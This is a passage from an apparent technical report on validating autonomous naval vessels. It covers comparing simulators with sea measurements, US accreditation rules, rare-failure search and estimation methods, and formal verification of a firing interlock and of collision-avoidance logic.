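3. They measure each quantity at sea and in the simulator under matching conditions, using measurements that played no part in building the simulator.
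4. They state the error and how uncertain it is.
5. They state the operating envelope in which the comparison holds.

In a hypothetical example, engineers want to know how far away a patrol vessel's radar can detect a small wooden fishing boat. They make 25 approaches in calm water and 25 in three-metre waves, then simulate the same approaches.

| | Measured average | Simulated average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
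| Calm water | 6.0 km | 6.2 km | +0.2 km |
| Three-metre waves | 2.0 km | 6.1 km | +4.1 km |

In calm water, the measured ranges have a standard deviation of 0.5 km, so the average of 25 measurements is uncertain by about ±0.2 km. The simulator therefore overestimates the range by 0 to 0.4 km, an error the engineers accept.

In heavy seas it is badly wrong because its designers left out clutter, the radar echoes from the waves themselves. A radar detects a boat when the boat's echo is strong enough compared with the receiver's noise, *N*, plus the clutter, *C*. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If clutter is assumed, for simplicity, to be equally strong at every distance, the detection range *R* satisfies

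*R*⁴ = *K* / (*N* + *C*),

where *K* depends on the radar and the boat. Suppose clutter in calm water is 1 percent of the noise. Leaving it out changes the range by about 15 metres, far too little for 25 approaches to reveal. In three-metre waves, suppose clutter is 80 times the noise. The right-hand side is then about 81 times smaller than with no clutter, and the range is a third of what it was.

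The calm-water comparison would have given the same result with a good model of clutter, a bad one or none at all, so it can't show whether the simulation is accurate in heavy seas. An engineer who relied on it in heavy seas would expect the vessel to have nearly ten minutes to avoid a boat closing at 20 knots, when it would have a little over three.

More simulated runs would not help. They reduce the random error in the simulated average, but every run leaves out the same clutter.

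Oliver suggests judging a model by whether its range of uncertainty overlaps that of the real measurements. If they do not overlap, the model is essentially useless. The test is weak by itself because poor measurements make overlap more likely. With three calm-water approaches instead of 25, the uncertainty would be about 1.2 km either way, and a simulator wrong by a kilometre could pass. The second step guards against this if the engineers also limit the uncertainty they will accept. Oliver's advice to examine the extremes as well as the average is sound because the latest detections are the most likely to end in a collision.

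Engineers can test the simulator by filming real boats, recreating the same scenes in simulation and counting how often the classifier labels the two versions differently. They need to compare labels because a simulated picture may look real to a person but lack some texture that the classifier uses. A good score in simulation is even weaker evidence of real-world performance if the developers also trained the classifier on pictures from this simulator, because it may have learned the simulator's quirks.

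### The US rules on accreditation

Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that covers the department's simulations generally. The department's manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives detailed procedures for weapon tests. Both documents appear to be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, showed no changes to the instruction as of September 2026, and the department's list of manuals showed none to the manual as of July.

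The manual applies when simulated results replace live data that a test would otherwise need. The agency that runs the operational test, which checks how a weapon performs in realistic use, must accredit the simulator. At the start, the agency sets the criteria for acceptance, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The validation plan must name the quantities to compare, the conditions testers will vary, and any other conditions that could affect the results. Engineers must not validate a simulator with the data they used to create, fit or train it.

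When engineers have no live data for certain conditions, they may sometimes extrapolate from physical laws, but they must state the limitations, and the missing data may still prevent accreditation for those conditions. Under these rules, the patrol vessel's radar model could be acceptable for calm water but not for heavy seas.

These rules are good, but some are hard to carry out. The Department of Defense requires engineers to quantify a simulator's uncertainty, but Oliver writes that no trusted method for doing so exists yet. The department allows rough estimates when engineers cannot compare results with live data, so a reviewer should ask whether an error figure comes from measurements or judgement.

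Simulated opponents are even harder to validate. The Department of Defense makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether simulations represent foreign forces accurately. The agency may know an attack craft's speed and radar signature well, but nobody has measured how its crew would behave towards a kind of vessel they have never encountered.

A simulator's accreditation for one purpose does not carry over to another. A simulator good enough to show that an autonomous patrol vessel finds attackers may be useless for estimating how many trawlers it would fire on by mistake. Safety reviewers therefore need to check what the simulator was accredited for, as well as whether it was accredited.

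For programmes on its oversight list, the Pentagon's independent test office reviews the validation plans and analyses the results itself. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports congressional auditors' findings on that office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 in May 2025, though they had recovered to 45 by September. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The auditors found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Still, fewer people now check whether a simulator deserves its accreditation. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the office's test reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026), so outsiders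 have less chance of noticing a mistake.

### APAC24 and synthetic assurance

The Royal Navy has had to decide how much of the evidence for its Autonomous Pacific 24 (APAC24) should come from simulation and how much from demonstration. The APAC24 is a standard small boat with an added autonomy package. In October 2023 the Naval Authority Technical Group certified it to operate by remote control with nobody on board, but only for experiments and in limited areas.

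Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes the process from the perspective of the team that needed the certificate. The boat's trial team had a plan with criteria for success, but the regulators who watched the demonstration had no specific criteria for judging whether the boat was safe. Simulation does not solve this problem, because without criteria for a pass, even a thousand simulated runs are no easier to judge than one real run.

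A team can repeat trials of a boat as small as APAC24 until the certifying body is satisfied. Repeating trials of a large uncrewed ship would cost too much, so Baker and Balfour propose that the certifying body choose hundreds or thousands of trials to run in simulation. The results would show whether it was worth demonstrating the ship at the limits of its operating envelope or whether it needed more work first. They add that simulation "cannot be a final answer", because only live trials expose the decision software to the chaos of a real sea. Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, also says that simulation-based testing needs to be supplemented with formal evidence.

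The certificate is not strong evidence that simulation can support a safety case. It covers a remotely controlled boat in restricted waters, with an emergency stop that shuts off the automation if the link fails, and Baker and Balfour report no simulated results for it. They also ask whether regulators hold autonomous vessels to a higher standard than crewed ones out of mistrust. Perhaps some do, but regulators can ask for more evidence without requiring a higher level of safety, and they have centuries of experience with crewed ships and very little with autonomous ones.

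Oliver goes further and proposes "synthetic assurance", in which validated simulation supplies much of the evidence that regulators use. Engineers would compare the simulator with reality in steps, first with scale models if the risk warranted it, then in simple waters with fixed or placed targets, and finally in busy waters. At each step they would record the vessel's motion, speed, position, radar tracks and pictures, along with the tide and sea state, and collect data from the other vessels where possible. Because the software changes, they might retest it in the simulator every three months at first.

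The proposal cites three precedents. The International Maritime Organization accepts computer models of fluid flow when manufacturers scale up ballast water treatment systems, if experiments validate the models. The robotaxi company Waymo has combined billions of simulated miles with millions of real ones. Ford's BlueCruise has UK approval for hands-off driving on restricted routes, under a driver's supervision.

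The ballast-water case is the clearest example of a regulator relying on simulation, but also the easiest technically. Engineers can reproduce the same flow in a pipe as often as they like, whereas Oliver concedes that they are very unlikely to get the same ships in the same places in similar conditions twice. Both car makers also did a great deal of real driving. The precedents support using simulation alongside trials, but none involves a weapon, and Oliver gives no measured results from the proposed method.

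### Simulated encounters and a future war

In wartime, the navy might want the vessel to break the ordinary collision-avoidance rules to gain an advantage. Oliver calls such behaviour "much harder to validate in the real world". Even if a simulator reproduced every individual encounter perfectly, nobody could show that its encounters occur in the same proportions as those of a future war.

The overall failure rate is the sum of *qᵢfᵢ* over all types of encounter, where *qᵢ* is the share of encounters of type *i* and *fᵢ* is the probability of failure in an encounter of that type. A validated simulator can estimate each *fᵢ* but not the shares, because the testers choose how often each type occurs in the simulation.

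Suppose, with invented figures, that the patrol vessel fails in one in 100,000 routine encounters, but in one in 50 encounters where civilian boats flee towards it from gunfire. If fleeing boats make up 0.1 percent of encounters, the overall failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If they make up 20 percent, it is about 400 in 100,000. Simulating another million missions would not show which rate to use.

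Testers had the same difficulty with dust, but they could look up how often it occurs in the strait. Past wars and intelligence reports give some guidance about the next war, but an enemy who learns that fleeing boats confuse the vessel can arrange for more of them. The Department of Defense already counts combat as a source of live data for validation, and Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to test autonomous systems in combat when possible. Combat data could improve the next simulator but would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the vessel for the first time.

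Testers can avoid guessing how often each type of encounter will occur by reporting the failure probability for the worst type. If that probability is below one in 100,000, it is also below one in 100,000 for any mixture of the types tested. However, the list must include every type of encounter that will occur in the war, and nobody can prove that it does. Testers also still have to estimate how often variations occur within a type, such as the different speeds and angles at which boats flee, because the failure probability for that type depends on them.

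The objection therefore holds against using simulation to estimate a wartime failure rate, but not against using it to find kinds of failure. Under the collision regulations, when two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must normally give way. Testers often simulate this with two vessels, although, as Oliver points out, real crossings can be much less tidy. If they add a third vessel and the collision-avoidance program switches back and forth between two escape turns without completing either, a single run shows that the program can fail this way in the simulator. The testers do not need to know how often three vessels will meet in a war to learn this.

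When a weapon fails in a simulated encounter, engineers need to check that the fault lies in its program and not in the simulator. They do this by examining the code and repeating the encounter at sea with wide safety distances. If the failure recurs, they have a fault to correct. If it does not, the simulator may contain an error, which they should know before trusting runs that showed no failures.

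## Finding rare failures in simulation

Suppose the patrol vessel collides with another craft on one mission in a million (an invented figure, like all the vessel's numbers). Those collisions alone would make up half of the roughly two failures per million missions that the commander allows. Testers who simulated a million ordinary missions would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no collision.

They can do much better than this, but they first have to decide whether to look for a failure, which takes only one simulated collision, or to estimate how often failures would happen in real traffic. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat the two tasks separately in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook that was free online by 2025, and call the search for failures falsification. A session at the JuliaCon (2025) programming conference applied the book's algorithms to two aircraft flying towards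 each other, where a series of unlucky observation errors can mislead the controller into a collision.

Most of these methods treat the vessel's software as a black box. Testers control the inputs and watch the results without examining the code, so the methods work on a neural network as well as on hand-written code. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main families of methods.

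### Scenario grids and coverage

The simplest search is a grid. Testers choose the features of an encounter that matter, divide each into a few ranges, and simulate at least one encounter for every combination. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid for an autonomous ship. The features are the density of each of two types of nearby vessel (none, low or high) and the shortest time to a collision (short or long), which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations.

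Scenario coverage is the share of these combinations that testers have tried. If testers track it and have simulated 17 of the 18 combinations, they can see which one is missing. Without tracking it, they might not notice that a million random runs included none with dense traffic.

But grids soon become too large. Eighteen settings with ten values each give 10¹⁸ combinations. Testers can instead use pairwise coverage, in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of each other setting. A few hundred well-chosen runs can achieve this, but they may miss a collision that happens only when three settings have particular values.

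A high coverage figure can also mislead, because testers decide how wide the ranges are. The cell "dense traffic, short time to collision" includes thousands of arrangements of boats, but one safe run is enough to count the whole cell as covered. A team can raise its coverage without more testing by merging cells. A reviewer told that coverage is 100 percent should therefore ask what one cell contains. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, which describes a Norwegian prototype, recommends that a scenario generator search for poor performance as well as establish sufficient coverage.

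### Searching with a safety score

To direct a search, testers need to know how close each run came to failure. Suppose the patrol vessel must always stay at least 100 metres from other craft. If *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest craft at time *t*, the run's score is

*ρ* = min [*d*(*t*) − 100],

where the minimum is over all times in the run. A run whose closest approach is 140 metres scores +40, and one whose closest approach is 70 metres scores −30, which is a failure. An optimisation program changes the other boats' starting positions and speeds, keeps the changes that lower the score, and repeats. With only a pass or a fail for each run, it would have nothing to follow until it happened on a collision.

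In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) used such scores to test the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements for safe distance, mission completion and compliance with the collision regulations in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. The language has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and a computer can calculate a run's score directly from the rule.

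The team then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested encounter and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose it predicts a score between 60 and 100 for one untested crossing and between −20 and 200 for another. The second crossing is the better choice for the next simulation, even though its average is higher, because only that crossing might be a failure. The program updates the model after each run and stops when a run breaks a requirement or when the model covers all the chosen encounters to the confidence the testers asked for.

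Torben and colleagues report that the method completed the verification in feasible time and found failures that manual or brute-force testing would have had difficulty detecting. The method is therefore useful for finding failures, but it gives weaker assurance when it finds none, because a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. A collision-avoidance program may turn left for a boat at one bearing and right for a boat half a degree further round. If the program hesitates and collides in a narrow strip of bearings between the two, the model could still predict safe scores there from safe runs on both sides, and its stated confidence would rest on a false assumption.

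### Searching for sharp changes in behaviour

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory look for these sharp changes. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario changes the outcome. For example, an underwater vehicle might get home safely with an obstacle in one place but run out of power with the obstacle a few metres further north. A pair of scenarios like this helps engineers see what the vehicle's decision depends on and choose which sea trials to run. The choice matters because military test ranges can run very few trials (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*).

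The search runs a first batch of scenarios, then favours new ones where neighbouring results differ or where results are sparse. Afterwards, a second program groups the runs by outcome and pairs each run with the nearest one that ended differently.

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) first tested the search on artificial functions whose boundaries were already known. With two inputs, the search found the boundaries in under 1,000 samples. With three, it needed more than 10,000 to cover 90 percent of them, and the rival methods covered only about half as much. Adding inputs that had no effect reduced the basic search's precision (the share of samples close to a boundary) by about 90 percent. A version that estimated each input's importance and scaled the inputs accordingly lost only about 15 percent.

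The team then tested a simulated underwater vehicle with 18 variable settings, chosen with advice from Navy test engineers at Keyport in Washington State. The vehicle had to follow waypoints, hold its position in three areas, reach a transmission area on time, avoid obstacles and a forbidden zone, and return home. The start time mattered because the tidal current reached 3 metres per second, the vehicle's top speed. The team submitted a million runs chosen by the adaptive search and another million spread evenly over the settings. After it discarded impossible scenarios, such as an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 883,000 adaptive runs and 850,000 evenly spread runs remained. The team sorted these by whether the vehicle met only its mission goals, only its safety goals, both or neither.

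The experiment shows that such a search can run on a realistic mission, but it cannot show what share of the boundaries the search found, because nobody knew where they all were. It also does not show how often real vehicles fail, because the developers deliberately made the software make poor decisions so that all four outcomes would be common.

The team later used the method to design trials of a real underwater vehicle at Keyport. While preparing the trials, Mullins found that the same scenario could end differently when simulated again, because a small error in the vehicle's estimate of its position could greatly change when it decided to go home. Testers should therefore repeat any scenario near a boundary before recording it as safe.

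### Adaptive stress testing

A search that can move other boats in any way will soon find collisions that hardly matter. For example, if six trawlers surround the patrol vessel and ram it, no steering program could prevent the collision. Adaptive stress testing avoids many of these cases by searching for the most likely series of events that ends in a failure.

*Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* describes the search as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation and earns a reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, makes the choices. For the patrol vessel, the search would work like this:

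1. At each step of the simulation, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as an error in the radar range or a turn by a trawler.
2. The simulator works out how the patrol vessel responds.
3. The algorithm receives a high reward for a collision and loses reward for unlikely disturbances.
4. Over thousands of runs, it learns to cause collisions with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

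If the disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ are independent, the aim is to find the series that ends in a collision and has the largest value of

log *P*(*x*₁) + log *P*(*x*₂) + … + log *P*(*x*ₜ).

To find the likelier failures, engineers can include probability in the cost that an ordinary optimiser minimises. Stanford AI Lab gives this cost as *c*′(*X*) = *c*(*X*) − *λp*(*X*), where *X* is a series of disturbances, *c*(*X*) falls as the series gets closer to a failure, *p*(*X*) is the probability of the series, and *λ* sets how much that probability counts.

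Suppose three moderate radar errors in a row cause a collision, and each has a probability of one in 20, giving a joint probability of one in 8,000. A complete radar failure at the critical moment also causes a collision, but its probability is one in 100,000. Adaptive stress testing should favour the three errors, even though more has to go wrong. Engineers could easily overlook this case because they tend to ask what happens when the radar breaks.

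The probability of a collision can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to one, because many other paths can also end in a collision. Suppose the likeliest path has a probability of one in a billion, and 2,000 slightly different paths each have half that probability. Together, the paths have a probability of about one in a million, 1,000 times that of the likeliest path alone. The algorithm can also get stuck on one kind of collision and miss others, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety.

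Some developers now use failure searches in training as well as in testing. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for a learned program that steers a vessel. This is sensible, but testers then need a different search for the final assessment, just as they keep training recordings out of the test data.

### The share of failures found is not a failure rate

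Suppose a search runs 1,000 simulations and finds 400 collisions. The 40 percent rate measures how effectively the search produces collisions. The vessel's actual rate could be one collision per million missions, because the search selected encounters that rarely occur.

A fall in the number of collisions found also does not measure how much safer the vessel has become. Suppose 390 of the 400 collisions come from a fault that would cause one collision in ten million missions, and the other ten come from a fault that would cause nine in ten million. Correcting the first fault would remove 97.5 percent of the collisions found in the search but only 10 percent of those expected at sea. The correction is worthwhile, but a programme that reported it as a fortyfold improvement in safety would be badly wrong.

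### Plain random sampling and importance sampling

To estimate a rate, testers need a traffic model, which gives the probability of each thing that might happen on a mission. Let *x* stand for everything that chance decides on one mission, and let *f*(*x*) be its probability in the traffic model. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the mission ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. In plain random sampling, testers draw *N* missions from the traffic model and divide the number of collisions by *N*:

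*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ).

If the true probability is *p*, the relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by *p*) is

√[(1 − *p*) / (*Np*)] ≈ 1 / √(*Np*).

For a relative error of 10 percent, testers need to see about 100 collisions (*Np* ≈ 100). At one collision in a million missions, that takes about 100 million runs. If each run takes a minute, 1,000 computers would need 69 days. The rule of three requires far fewer runs, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate.

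Importance sampling makes collisions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw missions from a different distribution *g*(*x*), the proposal distribution, and weight each collision by how much less likely it is in the traffic model:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ).

For example, suppose the patrol vessel collides only if a trawler turns across its bow and its radar drops out at that moment. Each event happens on one mission in 1,000, independently of the other, so the probability of a collision is one in a million. The testers raise the probability of each event to one half. In 300 runs, they should see about 75 collisions. Each counts as (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 of a collision, so the estimate is

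75 × 0.000004 / 300 = 0.000001.

The relative error is again about 10 percent, but reaching it takes 300 runs instead of 100 million. Before correction, the share of runs that end in a collision is 25 percent, which is 250,000 times the true rate.

The method is so efficient in this example because the testers already knew what causes the collisions. If they had raised only the probability of the turn, they would have needed about 200,000 runs. With a real simulator, they would start with thousands of chance events and little idea which ones matter. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete self-driving system that included neural networks using adaptive importance sampling, in which the program improves the proposal as results come in.

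A poor proposal can also give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the patrol vessel can also collide because of a steering jam, which happens on five missions in a million. The true collision rate is then about six in a million. If the testers don't know about the jam and leave its probability unchanged, there is a more than 99.8 percent chance that it won't occur in their 300 runs. They will then report a rate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 percent. If the jam does occur, a single run may carry so much weight that the estimate jumps above 1 percent. The formula gives the correct rate only when averaged over many repetitions of the whole set of runs, and the testers do just one set.

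Testers can reduce this danger by searching for as many kinds of failure as possible before choosing a proposal, and by comparing the results of several proposals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that fits a fast statistical stand-in for the system and uses it to search for failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall probability of failure. This makes good use of slow simulation runs, but the estimate can omit kinds of failure that the search misses.

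### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Before the patrol vessel hits another craft, it must come within 500 metres of it, then 200, 100, 50 and 20. If *p*₁ is the probability of reaching the first distance, and each later *p*ₖ is the probability of reaching the next distance after reaching the one before, then

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆.

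Suppose the testers have chosen the distances so that each of the six probabilities is one tenth, which makes *p* one in a million. They proceed as follows:

1. They simulate 5,400 missions. In about 540 of them, the vessel comes within 500 metres of another craft, and the program saves the state of the simulation at that moment.
2. They start 5,400 new runs from the saved states, with fresh chance events from then on. About 540 of these reach 200 metres.
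3. They repeat this for each distance until about 540 runs end in a collision.

If *R*ₖ of the *n* runs at stage *k* reach the next distance, the estimate is

*p̂* = (*R*₁/*n*) × (*R*₂/*n*) × … × (*R*₆/*n*).

If the runs are independent, the square of the relative error is about

Σ (1 − *p*ₖ) / (*np*ₖ) = 6 × 9/*n* = 54/*n*.

Setting this equal to 0.01, for a relative error of 10 percent, gives *n* = 5,400. The six stages together need 32,400 runs, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling. With 1,000 computers, the runs could be finished in just over half an hour.

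The runs are not fully independent, because many of them start from the same saved state. The 540 collisions at the end might all come from three of the original missions, perhaps three encounters with the same type of ferry. The testers would then have much less evidence than 540 independent collisions would provide. They can check for this by tracing the final runs back to the original missions and by repeating the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimates vary.

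Distance may also be the wrong measure of danger. If the radar fails while a fast boat is still two kilometres away, a collision may already be likely, but the program will classify the run as safe and will not copy it. The estimate could then miss most collisions of this kind unless the testers start with many more runs. A measure that combines distance with closing speed and the state of the radar might be better, but the testers can choose one only if they have some idea of how the vessel fails.

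### When the traffic model is wrong

The true rate depends on how often each type of encounter occurs, as with the boats fleeing gunfire, and on which events tend to occur together. In the importance-sampling example, the trawler's turn and the radar dropout were independent. Suppose that in reality heavy rain disturbs the radar and makes fishermen turn for harbour, so that both happen on one mission in 50,000. The collision rate from this cause is then 20 times the estimate. Importance sampling and splitting would both give the wrong figure, because they take their probabilities from the traffic model.

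Reviewers should therefore ask for the rate under several plausible traffic models. If it ranges from one in a million to one in 50,000, that range is more useful than one model's estimate, even if the estimate has an error of only 10 percent. With importance sampling, testers can often calculate the rate under each new model from the existing runs by changing *f*(*x*) in the weights, if the proposal distribution produced enough of the encounters that are common under the new model.

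### Groups of vessels

The maritime experiments described here each tested one autonomous vessel, though a navy may want to send out several patrol vessels together. Vázquez and colleagues put a single autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel. When conditions changed in ways the ship's designers had not planned for, the team's software adjusted its controller and kept the ship within the stated limits in 14 of 20 test variants. The limits were very loose. One was met as long as the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stayed below 95 percent. The experiment demonstrates a technique on a simplified model and is not evidence that a real ship, or a group of ships, would be safe.

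Failures are harder to search for in groups because each vessel adds its own position, heading and speed to the simulation settings. Ten vessels also form 45 pairs, any of which might collide. Faults can affect all the vessels at once, since they run the same software and may receive the same false satellite signal. Adaptive stress testing could in principle handle a group if the algorithm chose disturbances for every vessel and based the score on the smallest distance between any two, but the search would be much larger.

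Testers can use the results for a single vessel to estimate part of the risk for a group. If each of ten vessels collides with outside traffic on one mission in a million, the probability that any of them does so on a joint mission is at most ten in a million, even if their failures are linked. This assumes that sailing together does not change how each vessel or the traffic around it behaves. The limit also excludes collisions between the patrol vessels themselves. For example, two of them might meet head-on and keep turning toward the same side to avoid each other, which could not happen in a test with only one vessel.

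## Mathematical verification of control logic

A test bench can put the patrol vessel's release interlock through 300,000 calls for fire in a little over eight hours, but all of those tests could miss a fault that depends on an unusual order of events. Mathematical verification covers every order of events that a model allows. Engineers first write a model of the program and its surroundings, a specification, and their assumptions, such as how quickly the vessel can slow down. In model checking, a computer examines every state the model can reach. In theorem proving, engineers build a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the specification, and a computer checks each step.

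The model being verified can be a simplified diagram or the source code itself. Engineers can check a diagram before anyone has written the program, but the proof, like a pure software simulation, will not reveal coding mistakes made later.

### The firing rule in temporal logic

The interlock's rule is that a shot requires an impact point inside the declared area and current consent, meaning that the commander's authority is in force and the operator has not overridden. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time, expresses the rule as

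G (release → (inside ∧ consent)).

G means "at all times", the arrow means "implies", and ∧ means "and". The formula is false if the gun ever fires while either condition is unmet.

A gun that never fires also satisfies this rule, so engineers usually add a second one:

G ((call ∧ G (inside ∧ consent)) → F release).

F means "now or at some later time". If the planner calls for fire and both conditions hold from then on, the gun must eventually fire. The formula sets no deadline, so a shot an hour late would satisfy it. A navy would therefore want to add a time limit.

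### Model checking the interlock

Suppose the programmers of our invented vessel wrote the interlock in two steps. In the first, while waiting, the interlock checks whether the impact point is inside the area and records a pass if it is. In the second, which follows a pass, it checks consent, fires if consent is current, and otherwise goes back to waiting.

The engineers' model tracks the interlock's stage (waiting, area passed or firing), whether the impact point is inside the area, and whether consent is current, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Between the interlock's steps, the impact point can move into or out of the area, and consent can begin or end. Nobody can predict what the learned planner will do, so the engineers assume it is always calling for fire. They also assume that firing takes no time, so nothing else changes during a shot.

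The model checker begins with the vessel waiting, the impact point outside the area and no consent. It lists every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. After five moves it reaches a state that breaks the first rule, and it prints the path:

| Move | Event | Stage | Impact point | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Waiting | Outside | No |
| 1 | The gun turns towards the area | Waiting | Inside | No |
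| 2 | The commander gives authority | Waiting | Inside | Yes |
| 3 | The interlock checks the area | Area passed | Inside | Yes |
| 4 | The vessel's position changes | Area passed | Outside | Yes |
| 5 | The interlock checks consent and fires | Firing | Outside | Yes |

The interlock fired based on an out-of-date area check. The four tests that fully covered its conditions would not have revealed this, because no condition changes during any of them.

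The programmers repair the fault by making the interlock check the area again in the same step that it checks consent and fires. On the second run, the model checker reaches nine of the 12 states and then finds no new ones. In the three unreachable states, the gun fires with the impact point outside the area, without consent, or both. The rule therefore holds in this model for missions of any length, whatever the planner does.

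The result depends on the assumption that firing takes no time. Suppose the real gun needs a tenth of a second after the last check, and in that time a wave tips the barrel up by half a degree. A shell that leaves at 800 metres per second, aimed at a point two kilometres away, would land more than a kilometre too far (ignoring air resistance), well beyond the interlock's 200-metre margin. The engineers would have to include the delay in the model or show that the gun's stabiliser keeps the barrel steady enough.

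Models also grow quickly, because each extra yes-or-no item doubles the number of states, and 40 such items make about a trillion. Engineers limit this growth by leaving out detail, as they did here by using "inside" instead of coordinates. Better software has also helped. Many checkers turn the question into a long formula of yes-or-no variables, then use a program called a solver to look for values that make it true. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds over 80 competition problems, while the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. Some checkers can now work on real code. *SMACCM* (Trustworthy Systems) records that researchers used model checking in 2014 to prove properties of the code of eChronos, a small operating system used to fly a quadcopter.

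### Theorem proving for continuous motion

A moving vessel's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no computer can list them all. A theorem covers them with algebra. Suppose the patrol vessel is at distance *d* from an anchored ship, approaches it at speed *v*, and brakes at a constant rate *b*. Then *d* changes at the rate −*v*, and *v* changes at the rate −*b*. Consider the quantity

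*E* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The rate of change of *E* is −*v* + *vb*/*b*, which is zero, so *E* stays constant during braking. When the vessel stops, *v* is zero and the remaining distance equals *E*. If *E* was positive when braking began, the vessel therefore stops short of the ship. This holds for every speed and distance. At 10 metres per second, with braking of half a metre per second squared, the vessel needs 100 metres to stop, and a two-second delay before braking adds another 20.

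Researchers have applied the same kind of reasoning to ACAS X, an airliner collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, using a very large table of scores that an optimisation program calculated. Reviewers cannot check the table by reading it, just as they cannot check a neural network by reading its weights.

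Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, first proved a theorem about the aircraft and then compared the system's table of advice with it. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they calculated the lowest path that a pilot who obeys could fly. The path curves while the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, then becomes a straight climb. A pilot who climbs harder will be above that path, so another aircraft is safe if it stays far enough below the path or off to the side. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, gave the full proof and extended it to advice that is safe only if the system can correct it later.

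The proof requires a condition of the form "at every future time, the aircraft are far enough apart", which is slow to evaluate in flight. The team derived a second formula that is quick to compute and proved that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits this pair of formulas to study how to rewrite a proved model while keeping its proof valid.

In the 2015 study, the team checked 648.6 billion points in the table. Assuming that pilots reacted after three seconds, the table gave advice that could lead to a near-collision at 2.3 percent of the points, although safer advice was available. In one case, with a pilot who reacted at once, the table advised against climbing. The aircraft levelled off into the path of another and came too close about 20 seconds later. The team traced this largely to poor estimates of timing in the table, and the developers began to improve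 them.

The 2.3 percent is not a failure rate, because some of the points hardly ever occur in flight and the model assumed that a pilot follows each piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct itself. The other 97.7 percent includes points from which no available advice could be proved safe. The study also left out situations that fall between the table's points, where ACAS X blends neighbouring scores.

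Both studies assumed that the other aircraft flies straight, and the 2015 comparison also assumed perfect sensors. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer dropped the assumption of straight flight in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). They treated the encounter as a game in which each pilot chooses independently, and proved that under stated conditions the protected aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, however the other pilot flies. They had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can accelerate, because nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. A proof for the patrol vessel would need a similar limit, and a fast attack boat might well exceed it.

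### Writing the collision regulations as formulas

"No near-collision" is easy to state as a formula. The international collision regulations are harder because, as *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) explains, they address human readers and contain few numbers. The give-way vessel in a crossing must take "early and substantial" action, for instance. Engineers might decide that this means a turn of at least 30 degrees within 60 seconds, and write

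G (crossing from starboard → F≤60 s turn of at least 30°).

A program can check this formula, but engineers choose its two numbers (the ones here are invented). A proof that the patrol vessel satisfies the formula would not show that a maritime court would agree with their choice.

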